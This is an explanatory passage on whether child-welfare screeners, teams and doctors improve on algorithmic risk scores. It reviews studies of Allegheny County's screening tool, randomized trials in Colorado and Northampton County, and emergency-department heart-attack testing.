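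## What did call screeners' overrides achieve in Allegheny County?

Allegheny County's hotline is a good place to look for useful private information. A call screener has just talked to a person who knows the family, and the county's risk score reflects very little of that conversation. Someone choosing between similar résumés has much less information of their own with which to correct a biased recommendation.

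### How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of child abuse. Screeners have a choice only about the remaining reports, most of which allege neglect. For each of these, the screener takes the call, checks the family's county records and runs the tool. Then a supervisor makes the final decision.

The original tool combined two statistical models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the first report out. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score in the household. The current tool predicts only removal from the home, using linked records of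 earlier reports, courts, jails, other county services and births. Race is not an input. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool is still in use and that its latest version, the third, dates from July 2019.

The tool makes a recommendation only for the highest and lowest risks. If the score is 18 or more and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. The county originally called these cases mandatory screen-ins, but supervisors could always override the default if they documented their reasons.

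The county added a low-risk default in November 2018. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' 2023 draft, it first covered reports with a score below 10 and no child under 12. In October 2019 the county extended it to reports with a score of up to 12 and no child under 7. The tool recommends closing these reports, but a screener can send one for investigation without special approval. For reports that fall between the low-risk and high-risk defaults, the screener sees only a number, so neither closing nor investigating the report is strictly an override.

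Screeners can look up the records the tool uses, but their advantage over it comes from the call. They learn what the caller saw, how the caller knows the family and who is in the home this week. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, also mention the caller's tone and background noises. However, screeners usually don't find out what happened to a family after their decision, so they can learn little about which of these clues are worth acting on.

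Overrides of the high-risk default are common, though the rate depends on how researchers count. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers closed 34% of the reports with a high-risk flag between August 2016 and December 2017. The figure is 37% in Cheng and Chouldechova's data for December 2016 to July 2018. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) put it at 21%, but they counted children rather than reports and used scores that the county had recalculated after discovering a fault in the tool.

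### When the tool showed the wrong score

The fault gave researchers an unusual chance to see what workers do when an algorithm is wrong. Some database queries returned zero instead of, for example, the number of earlier events in a family's history. The displayed scores therefore tended to be too low, although most were correct or nearly correct. Screeners didn't know about the problem, which Cheng and Chouldechova say lasted until February 2019. The county later recalculated the scores with the right inputs. In these studies, the "correct" score means the recalculated one, which can still be a poor estimate of a particular child's risk.

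Suppose two reports both show a score of 13. The score is correct for one, but the other would have scored 18 if a query hadn't missed a parent's arrests. A screener who relied only on the score would treat the two reports alike. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others.

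Among reports whose correct score would have earned a high-risk flag, call screeners investigated about the same share whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were clearly paying some attention to the tool, although screeners who ignored it could produce the same pattern. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58% of the reports that should have had the flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

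Investigators, who never see the score, often agreed that these families needed attention. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigations were apparently worthwhile by the county's own standards. But nobody knows how many of the families whose reports workers closed also needed help, which is the selective labels problem again.

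The evidence that workers can recognize a false alarm is much weaker. They investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly flagged as high-risk, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. A 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by the same three researchers, counted only 41 mistakenly flagged reports. With so few, the standard error of the 57% is about 8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

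The 2022 version also found hints of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Workers seemed to investigate reports with a mistaken flag more often than similar reports without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The sample is too small to be sure. Still, screeners can simply recommend an investigation if they doubt a low score, but they have to persuade a supervisor if they doubt a flag.

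### Private information, or records the tool had missed?

While the fault lasted, a parent's arrests could be private information, because the screener could look them up but the tool received a zero. Once the county fixed the query, the arrests became shared information. The study therefore mostly shows that workers can compensate when a tool is missing inputs it should have. That ability is useful because such faults are common, but the study isn't evidence that listening to the caller improves on a tool that is working properly.

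De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't determine whether workers noticed the errors from the call or the records. They think access to the records was a key reason for the workers' success. A caller could also have mentioned the arrests that the query had missed.

One result in the 2022 version hints that workers knew something even the correct score missed. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low, after adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. The display error would have made no difference if workers had merely worked out the correct score for themselves. After an investigation, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were almost three times as high when the displayed score had been too low, so investigators apparently took what workers had noticed seriously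 too.

That could be what the caller said. But the fault replaced real counts with zeros, so it probably affected families with long records most, and workers may give a long record more weight than the model does. The researchers could also partly predict the errors from other facts about each case, so the fault was far from a random experiment. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would compare reports with identical inputs, as ExpertTest does, to see whether the ones workers chose to investigate turned out worse.

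### New and experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that screeners caught the errors partly because they had learned the job before the tool was introduced and were used to reading the records themselves. If so, the benefit could disappear as those workers left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before and after August 2016, with 16 junior ones who had started later. Another 49 people were only temporary workers there.

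Junior screeners' decisions followed the score somewhat more closely than senior screeners' did. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Senior screeners also recommended more investigations in general, with a difference of about 6 percentage points at the average score of 13.

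More experienced screeners were not clearly better at handling wrong scores. Among reports without a high-risk flag, when the displayed score was too low, the chance of an investigation rose by about 14 percentage points with senior screeners, 15 with junior ones and 14 with temporary ones. People who had never done the job without a score also caught these errors, which makes long experience a less likely explanation than the records or the call. However, a supervisor reviews every decision, and experienced supervisors may have made up for what the newer screeners missed.

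The study can't show whether senior screeners' extra investigations were a good idea. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment and made no claims about the quality of decisions. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, so senior screeners may have handled more serious reports than the data show.

### Racial gaps under the score and under the workers

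Black residents are about 13% of the county's population, but about half of its reports involve a Black child. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked how the gap between Black and white children would change if every decision followed the score. They compared the workers' real decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more.

After the original paper was accepted, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent them a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with the new data. The rule would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap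 of 7.1 points. The original gaps were 20 and 9 points, so the main result changed little.

A weakness of this comparison is that the rule would investigate about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. The researchers chose a cutoff of 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as the workers had ordered, but that is no longer true in the new data. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* made a fairer comparison by holding the number of investigations constant. The gap between Black children and all others was then 15 points under the score alone and 9 points under the workers, a difference of 6 points instead of 11.

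A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers had useful information, because random overrides would also narrow it. If workers had reversed 30% of the rule's decisions at random, they would have investigated about 57% of Black children and 50% of white children. That gap of about 7 points is the same size as the actual one. In the original data, workers disagreed with the rule on 38% of Black children, which is more than enough for random overrides to have narrowed the gap. They closed the reports of 22% whom the rule would have selected for investigation, and investigated 16% whom it would not have selected.

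The researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. The workers considered the whole situation described in a report and tried to adjust for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens says the worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, ignoring those convictions would narrow the racial gap. But this would change the weight given to information the tool also had, without adding any private information.

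The interviews are also weak evidence about the earlier decisions. They took place at least three years later, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers showed workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they tried to be fair, which may have influenced their answers.

Two other findings suggest that workers weren't deliberately correcting the score by race. The 2022 version found that the score affected workers' decisions about equally for Black children and others. Cheng and Chouldechova found that in 2019, after the county had fixed the fault, workers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score. After adjusting for the allegations and other details of the report, the difference was less than one point and could be due to chance. But this adjustment could hide bias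 that entered earlier, such as when a neighbor or teacher decided what to report.

It is unclear whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. In the original data, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new data, the workers did better, at 50.4% to the rule's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

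The measure of accuracy was also poor. An investigation counted as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone made another report within two months, but workers' decisions affect both outcomes. If the rule called for an investigation and workers closed the report, the child was less likely to enter foster care because nobody visited. The rule would then look wrong even though the family might have needed an investigation.

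### What changed when the tool arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that workers could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After the county introduced it, that gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap had been 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

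The table sets this result beside the earlier ones. All figures are gaps in percentage points.

| Source | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, by child | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022 version), by report | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, by report | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

The sources disagree about whether the tool itself narrowed the gap, possibly because they cover different years. The other studies' data begin in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' data run from 2010 into 2019, by which time the county had improved the model and fixed the fault. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was already narrowing before the tool arrived.

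Most of the improvement came from high-risk reports, where the default left workers the least discretion. According to the 2023 draft, this may be because the tool increased investigations of white children with high scores, whom workers had previously been less likely to investigate than Black children with similar scores. Limits on discretion may therefore have reduced the racial gap among high-scoring children compared with workers' earlier decisions, even though workers with discretion produced a smaller gap than the score alone would have.

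Rittenhouse and colleagues also report better decisions for both groups. After the tool arrived, workers closed fewer reports about children who were later removed from home, mainly because they investigated more high-risk reports. They also investigated fewer families whose children stayed at home, mainly among low- and medium-risk reports. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly half.

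Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract to the county, though the county did not commission this study. It did commission an independent evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, published in 2019. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues' summary of that evaluation, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions to close a report slightly less accurate. It also reduced the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy.

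These before-and-after comparisons estimate how much the algorithm improved the workers' decisions. They don't show whether the workers' overrides improved on the algorithm, because a tool could greatly improve workers' decisions even if most of their overrides were mistakes, as long as they followed it often enough.

### Is removal from the home the right target?

Nobody can directly observe whether a child was safe, so the studies that judge the quality of decisions rely partly or wholly on what the child-protection system did next. There are reasonable arguments for using removal from the home as a target. Removal is a serious outcome that a court should order only when there are urgent, unresolved dangers. Investigators and caseworkers also never see the score, so they can't remove a child just because it was high.

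But a removal is also a decision by the system the tool is supposed to improve. Workers sent the report about the visiting relative for investigation despite its low score. If, for example, the investigator persuaded the relative to leave and the child stayed safely at home, that override would look like a false alarm in data on removals. Only about 9% of the investigations in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data led to a removal within three months, so most investigations look unnecessary by this standard, including any that protected a child in another way.

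A fall in removals is just as ambiguous. The 2023 draft found that investigations of Black children led to fewer removals after the tool arrived, and it offered two explanations. The tool may have made children safer by leading workers to families earlier, when help at home could still work. Or it may have caused needless investigations of families who were unlikely to lose a child and whose reports workers would otherwise have closed.

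Bias in removals can also affect the score and any study that uses removals to evaluate it. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite evidence that poverty raises the risk of maltreatment and explains part of the racial difference in removals. Accurate predictions of removal will therefore reflect some mix of real danger and unequal treatment, and the Allegheny data can't cleanly separate the two. A randomized trial elsewhere instead measured children's hospital stays for injuries, which depend much less on the agency's decisions.

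Workers also disagree with the tool's target, because they care more about immediate danger than about the next two years. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring them on the tool's predictions to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing." This is a fair objection to treating every disagreement with the score as a mistake, but none of these studies measured how well workers predict immediate danger.

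### The critics and the county

The writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform worry that the county could someday use the score to make decisions without people, perhaps to save money. Other critics object that predictive tools are inaccurate, are trained on biased records and forecast what agencies do rather than actual abuse or neglect. Some also argue that debates about a tool's fairness distract from deeper problems in the child-welfare system.

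People who rely on public services leave more records for a model to use, so poverty is a particular concern. The original tool used public assistance records, but the second version, introduced in 2018, dropped them. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* estimated that relying on the original tool alone would have led to investigations of 65% of reports from poor neighborhoods and 54% of the rest. Workers who used the tool investigated 58% and 57%, respectively. As with race, random overrides would have narrowed this gap too, so the figures don't show that workers recognized which poor families were safe.

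County leaders reply that the tool never makes the decision and that they introduced it to make screening better and more consistent. In its documentation, the county acknowledges that investigations can harm families, but suggests that one may be worthwhile if it leads to better services. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county commissioned an ethical review before launch and the later evaluation. The county also disclosed the scoring fault and gave outside researchers the data to study it.

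The override rates support the county's claim that the tool has not replaced human judgment. But the tool is not a neutral source of information, because a high-risk flag changes what happens when a screener is unsure. An unsure screener can recommend closing a report that has no flag, but once a report is flagged, somebody has to justify leaving the family alone.

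## What do randomized trials of child-welfare risk scores show?

The Allegheny studies compare decisions from different years, or compare workers with a rule that nobody followed. A randomized trial gives a cleaner comparison because workers see scores only for randomly chosen families.

In *Better Together?*, revised in February 2026, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a randomized trial of a child-welfare risk score that they ran in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. On weekday mornings, teams of about six social workers there hear each child-welfare report read out, look up the family's records and agree on whether to investigate. They investigate about 30% of reports.

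The tool is a regression model that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. It uses several hundred facts about the family's past, mainly earlier contact with child protection. It uses nothing from the new report, so whatever the caller said is private information for the team. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. Unlike the Allegheny tool, it has no default that workers must override. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score but didn't monitor whether they did. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

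The trial assigned each family to a group at its first report and was designed to keep the family in that group for any later reports. The screen showed no score for control families. The analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 reports and uses statewide hospital records to measure outcomes. Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after a report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

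### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An earlier version of the paper reported 29% fewer.

| | January 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| Change in injury visits per child | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| Change in percent | −29% | −21% |
| p-value for injuries | below 0.05 | 0.068 |
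| Change in harm index, in standard deviations | −0.061 | −0.050 |

The two versions use different samples. In 2025, Grimon and Mills counted only children referred in the trial's first year, for whom they had at least eight months of later hospital data. They had a good reason to do this, because workers could see every family's score once the trial ended, which would blur any difference between the groups. But their registered plan didn't mention this restriction. The 2026 figures include all children, even those with only a few months of data. That may make a real effect look smaller, but it also gives the researchers less room to choose a favorable sample.

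The 21% figure is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 2% to one of roughly 40%. The evidence is slightly stronger for the harm index, which combines six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index fell by 0.050 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers registered a set of hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results. When the researchers counted only whether a child had any visit of each kind, not how many, the effect was smaller and could be due to chance.

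Much of the benefit seems to come from a few children with many visits. The top 1% of the harm index contains only about 47 children, and Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score kept about 20 children out of that group. Agencies most want to find these children, but an estimate based on so few could easily change in another trial.

The random assignment also had mistakes. The researchers dropped 238 children because the software had overwritten their original group, and an attempted repair moved 80 others from the control group to the group with scores. When the researchers assumed that the children who switched had the fewest hospital visits possible, the effect on the index shrank to 0.041 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.101. That assumption is deliberately harsh, so the mistakes probably don't explain the result, but the result is not very robust.

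### The same scores but different children

The teams investigated about the same share of children with or without the score, both overall and among those with high scores, so more investigations of high-scoring children don't explain the result. The score instead changed which children the teams chose to investigate.

Randomization makes it possible to test this by comparing children whose reports the teams closed. The county didn't investigate any of these children, so if those in the score group were safer, the teams with the score were probably better at recognizing which families didn't need an investigation. Among closed cases, the harm index was 0.060 standard deviations lower in the score group than in the control group, although the difference is only borderline significant. Some families received voluntary services after their reports were closed, which could account for part of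 the difference.

Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the control group. They didn't normally see the score, so it probably didn't make them search harder.

The teams had no access to medical records, but the researchers could compare the teams' choices with children's earlier hospital visits. In the control group, among children with scores of 16 to 20, those the teams investigated had experienced 0.24 standard deviations less recent harm than those they didn't investigate. In the score group, the difference was close to zero. By this measure, the score helped the teams stop favoring less-harmed children for investigation, but didn't lead them to favor children who had been harmed more.

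The score may also have reduced a racial gap in investigations. Without it, teams were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The gap was 13 points smaller with the score, but the sample included only 170 Black children, so the reduction could be due to chance. It was clearer among children with below-median scores.

### Did the score free attention for other facts?

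Grimon and Mills propose that the score summarized the family's history, which let the teams concentrate on facts the tool didn't have. They describe the benefit with a simple model. A child has a true risk r, but the team perceives only m = r + ε, where ε is random noise. A sensible team relies partly on m and partly on the average risk of all children, giving m more weight when there is less noise. The variance of its remaining error is

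Var(r) × Var(ε) / (Var(r) + Var(ε)).

If both variances are 1, the error variance is 0.5. Halving the noise variance cuts the error variance to 0.33, so the team can investigate the same number of children and still choose better. But the score's reduction of noise is an assumption of the model, and the model can't show whether the team made better use of the call or of the family's records.

For evidence on that, the researchers sorted the notes teams wrote during their discussions into 131 topics and tried to guess from the topics whether a team had seen the score. The guesses were only slightly better than chance (0.55 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance), so the discussions changed only a little.

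The researchers then searched for words that might show what teams were paying attention to. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, from a baseline of 59%, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new," "prior" and "immediate," from a baseline of 65%. Only the second difference is significant at the 5% level. The researchers interpret it as a sign that teams were considering the new allegation in light of the family's past.

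That is plausible, but the word lists don't separate private information from shared information. "New" and "immediate" may refer to the call, while "prior" and "past" often refer to history that the tool already uses. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out that seeing the score simply reminded teams that the history mattered. The score also didn't clearly save time. Discussions averaged about 20 minutes, and the estimated saving of one minute could be due to chance.

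The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits the proposed mechanism better. They appeared almost entirely among children whose notes expressed uncertainty, whose cases took at least 15 minutes to discuss, or who had recently been to the hospital for a possible sign of maltreatment. But all of these groups also had more harm to prevent, so we might expect larger benefits for them under other explanations too.

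The strongest hint of private information is that the teams chose better without investigating more high-scoring children, so they must have used something besides the score. They could have used the caller's account, but they could also have used details in the family's records, because a single score from 1 to 20 leaves out most of what the tool's several hundred inputs contain. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare children with the same inputs, as in ExpertTest.

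### Did the team beat the algorithm?

Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either would have made alone. Their trial directly tested only whether the combination did better than people alone.

Like the before-and-after comparisons in Allegheny, a trial that compares people with and without a score can't show whether people who see the score do better than the algorithm alone. In the thousand-case example, the algorithm made 300 errors and one person working alone made 340. The trial would show a benefit if seeing the score cut that person's errors to 320, even though the algorithm alone would still do better. It would also show a benefit if the score cut them to 280, which is fewer than the algorithm's 300.

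No families in Colorado had their cases decided by the score alone, because the law doesn't allow it. The county must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and it can't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They divided the control group by what the workers did and what the algorithm would have done.

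| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Workers did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favors the algorithm, because it means that the algorithm never harms a child by skipping an investigation that the workers ordered. In the bottom left, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values. If y is the child's actual harm and R is the assumed benefit, the estimated harm is

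max(y − R, lowest possible harm).

In this calculation, a child with none of the relevant hospital visits has the lowest possible harm, so an investigation can't reduce it further, however large R is. This matters because about 59% of children in the control group had no later hospital visit of any kind.

When R was below one standard deviation, the team's results were better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. At larger values of R, the two were about equal. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, since children in foster care differed from other children by only about half that much on the index.

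The team did not clearly beat the algorithm, which would have been strong evidence of complementarity because the assumptions are so generous to the algorithm. Under these assumptions, the algorithm does at least as well as the workers alone, and the team beat the workers alone by only 0.050 standard deviations (90% interval 0.009 to 0.091). The team's estimated lead over the algorithm's best case is therefore at most 0.050, which the trial is too small to measure reliably. The estimate is compatible with complementarity, but this is weaker support than the paper's conclusion suggests.

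Outcomes for high-scoring children whose reports the teams closed help show whether workers should have followed the score a little more often. A rule like Allegheny's high-risk default would catch these children. In the control group, where teams couldn't see the score, children who scored 20 and were left alone later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the average child. In the group where teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1. Forcing teams to investigate these children might therefore have prevented a lot of harm in the control group, but probably much less in the score group.

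This is the trial's most direct evidence about overrides, and it favors the workers. When they saw the highest possible score and still closed the report, the child usually did about as well as other children. But the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 has a p-value of 0.070 and concerns only one score out of 20. An investigation might also have helped these children even if they later suffered no more harm than average.

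The algorithm was also a fairly weak benchmark. It couldn't use the current allegation, so a child with no history would get a low score even if the call was alarming. The county deliberately kept the inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own knowledge mattered. Beating this tool would show that the call contains useful information, but not that a team could beat a model that also had the text of the report.

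The researchers needed fewer assumptions to estimate whom the algorithm would have investigated. At the same overall investigation rate, it would have chosen more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own. Teams with the score kept these gaps smaller, although some of the differences are imprecisely estimated.

### In Douglas County, the score changed few decisions

Another Colorado trial, in Douglas County, had a less encouraging result. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated a similar tool there for a year, starting in February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built both tools. Martin Eiermann and colleagues call the trial's impact on decisions unexpectedly modest in their transcript study of the same county, which all three evaluators also worked on.

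The transcripts of 207 reports help explain why. They come from 41 usable recordings out of 52 recorded meetings. The trial randomly determined which teams could see the scores. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but largely ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they tended to discount it because it relied too much on old records or lacked the context of the new report. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision.

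The caseworkers weren't opposed to the tool in principle, and they were right that the scores lacked context, since the model used no information from the current report. But the scores were still informative. A child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal within two years, compared with less than 5% for a child with a score below 9. We can't tell from the transcripts whether the teams were right to discount the scores, because that depends on what later happened to the children.

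The count of two changed decisions is also a narrow measure of the score's influence. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score appears to have worked by changing which facts the teams discussed, and a team could be influenced in this way without saying it had changed its mind. The recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, when caseworkers were still getting used to it.

### A score for supervisors in Northampton County

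The newest trial concerns a later stage, when supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

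Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors shifted their help toward children with high scores. The simplest explanation is that they learned something from the score that they hadn't worked out from the records. That is a good reason to show supervisors a score, but we learn little about private information from this shift, because supervisors who followed the score in every case could have produced the same pattern.

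Fewer later reports may mean that children were safer, or that children in foster care had less contact with the people and situations that had led to earlier reports. Allegheny County's model for predicting new reports had a related problem. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Hospital visits are a better outcome measure in this respect, though they miss maltreatment that doesn't bring a child to a hospital.

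### Why the trials give different answers

| Trial | Decision | Who saw the score | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Whether to investigate | Teams of about six | Better choice of children and fewer injuries |
| Douglas County | Whether to investigate | Teams of caseworkers | Modest effect on decisions |
| Baron and colleagues | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Supervisors | More placements and services at the highest scores, and fewer later reports |

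How much private information people have depends on the stage of the decision. A screening team has the caller's account but hasn't met the family. By a later stage, an investigator may have visited the home and written down what they found, so a score based on old records might add less. The score still seems to have added something in Northampton, perhaps because supervisors handle many cases and can't read every file closely.

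The two Colorado counties used similar tools and similar teams, but the teams looked at the score at different points in the meeting. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial checked it after hearing the report and before discussing what to do. The Douglas County teams checked it after their first discussion, when they already had a view to defend. This could explain why the score changed the discussion in Grimon and Mills's trial, while the Douglas County teams mostly explained its flaws, but no trial has directly tested the effect of timing.

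The trials also assigned the score differently. Douglas County randomized by team and day, so the same family's score could be visible for one report and hidden for the next. That design works for measuring an immediate decision, but it makes effects on a child's health over many months hard to detect, so Grimon and Mills kept each family in one group.

Even their trial was small for its purpose. Judging by its margin of error, a trial of this size would reliably detect a change in the harm index of about 0.07 standard deviations, but the change it found was only 0.05. When a small trial finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lower one wouldn't have been significant. The true benefit may therefore be smaller than the 21% fall in injuries suggests. Small trials can also miss real effects, so a modest result in Douglas County doesn't establish that the score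 was useless there.

Effects may also fade as a tool becomes routine. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where a technical limitation let teams see the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and Vaithianathan helped build the Allegheny and Colorado tools, but it covers about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and had no detectable effect on higher-risk ones. The effect was concentrated in the first months and then weakened. Grimon and Mills saw no sign that workers learned from the score during their 17-month trial, which was too short to show whether the benefits would last.

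## Do doctors know things about patients that algorithms miss?

A doctor usually has more private information than a child-welfare screener, because the doctor meets the person the decision is about. In an emergency department, the doctor examines the patient, hears them describe the pain and sees how ill they look. A nurse may notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tell the doctor.

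Doctors also learn things that affect whether treatment makes sense, such as that a patient is too frail for surgery or doesn't want it. A doctor can agree with an algorithm that such a patient is probably having a heart attack and still be right not to order an invasive test, because the result wouldn't change the treatment. When a doctor seems to ignore a high risk, researchers therefore have to consider both whether the risk was lower than the record suggested and whether the patient could have benefited from testing or treatment.

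Emergency doctors' decisions about gastrointestinal bleeding contained information beyond the nine inputs of a simple score. Doctors should find it harder to add information to a model that uses thousands of facts from the medical record.

### Who gets tested for a heart attack?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built a model of that kind using 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. They studied heart attacks caused by a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Nothing done in the emergency department can definitively diagnose a blockage. That requires catheterization, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion. Catheterization is expensive and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, but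 a missed blockage can kill.

The model received 16,405 facts about each patient, including two years of diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results, and the main symptom recorded on arrival. It predicted whether a test would lead to treatment, usually a stent, which is a small tube that opens an artery. It didn't receive the doctor's notes or any results from the visit, including an important one, the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. The study compares doctors' decisions with the model's predictions, which the doctors never saw, so it contains no overrides in the strict sense.

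Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients they tested were then treated. The share treated was about 1% in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, compared with $46,000 for the highest-risk fifth. For 62% of the tests, the cost per year of life gained was above $150,000, a common limit for worthwhile care.

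Private information can't justify these low-value tests, because the researchers know the results. The doctors presumably chose to test the low-risk patients who worried them most. If what they had noticed was a good reason to test, more of those patients would have turned out to need treatment.

The doctors also seemed to miss many high-risk patients. They tested more often as predicted risk rose, but still tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. A doctor could reasonably reply that the untested patients had looked fine or had normal ECGs.

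### Checking the doctors' reasons for not testing

Nobody knows what tests would have found in the untested patients, which is the selective labels problem again. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that relying on the model's predictions for them would have been a serious mistake. In the data they set aside to check the model, doctors' tests found 266 patients who needed treatment. Taken literally, the model implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would find another 2,738, which is implausibly many.

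Part of this gap exists because the doctors made good use of important private information that the original model lacked. Among patients with an ECG, certain features of the recording predicted both whether the doctor ordered a test and whether the patient needed treatment, even after accounting for the model's prediction. Adding the recordings to the model lowered the predicted risk for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had an ECG.

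To find out whether they knew enough, the researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages or heart damage that doctors diagnosed later. In their framework,

chance of an adverse event = μ + ζb.

Here b is the chance of a blockage given everything the doctor knows, including what the record leaves out. μ is the rate of adverse events without a blockage, and ζ is the increase that an untreated blockage causes. If doctors had correctly recognized that patients with worrying records were safe, b would be close to zero and adverse events would be rare, however high the algorithm's predictions were.

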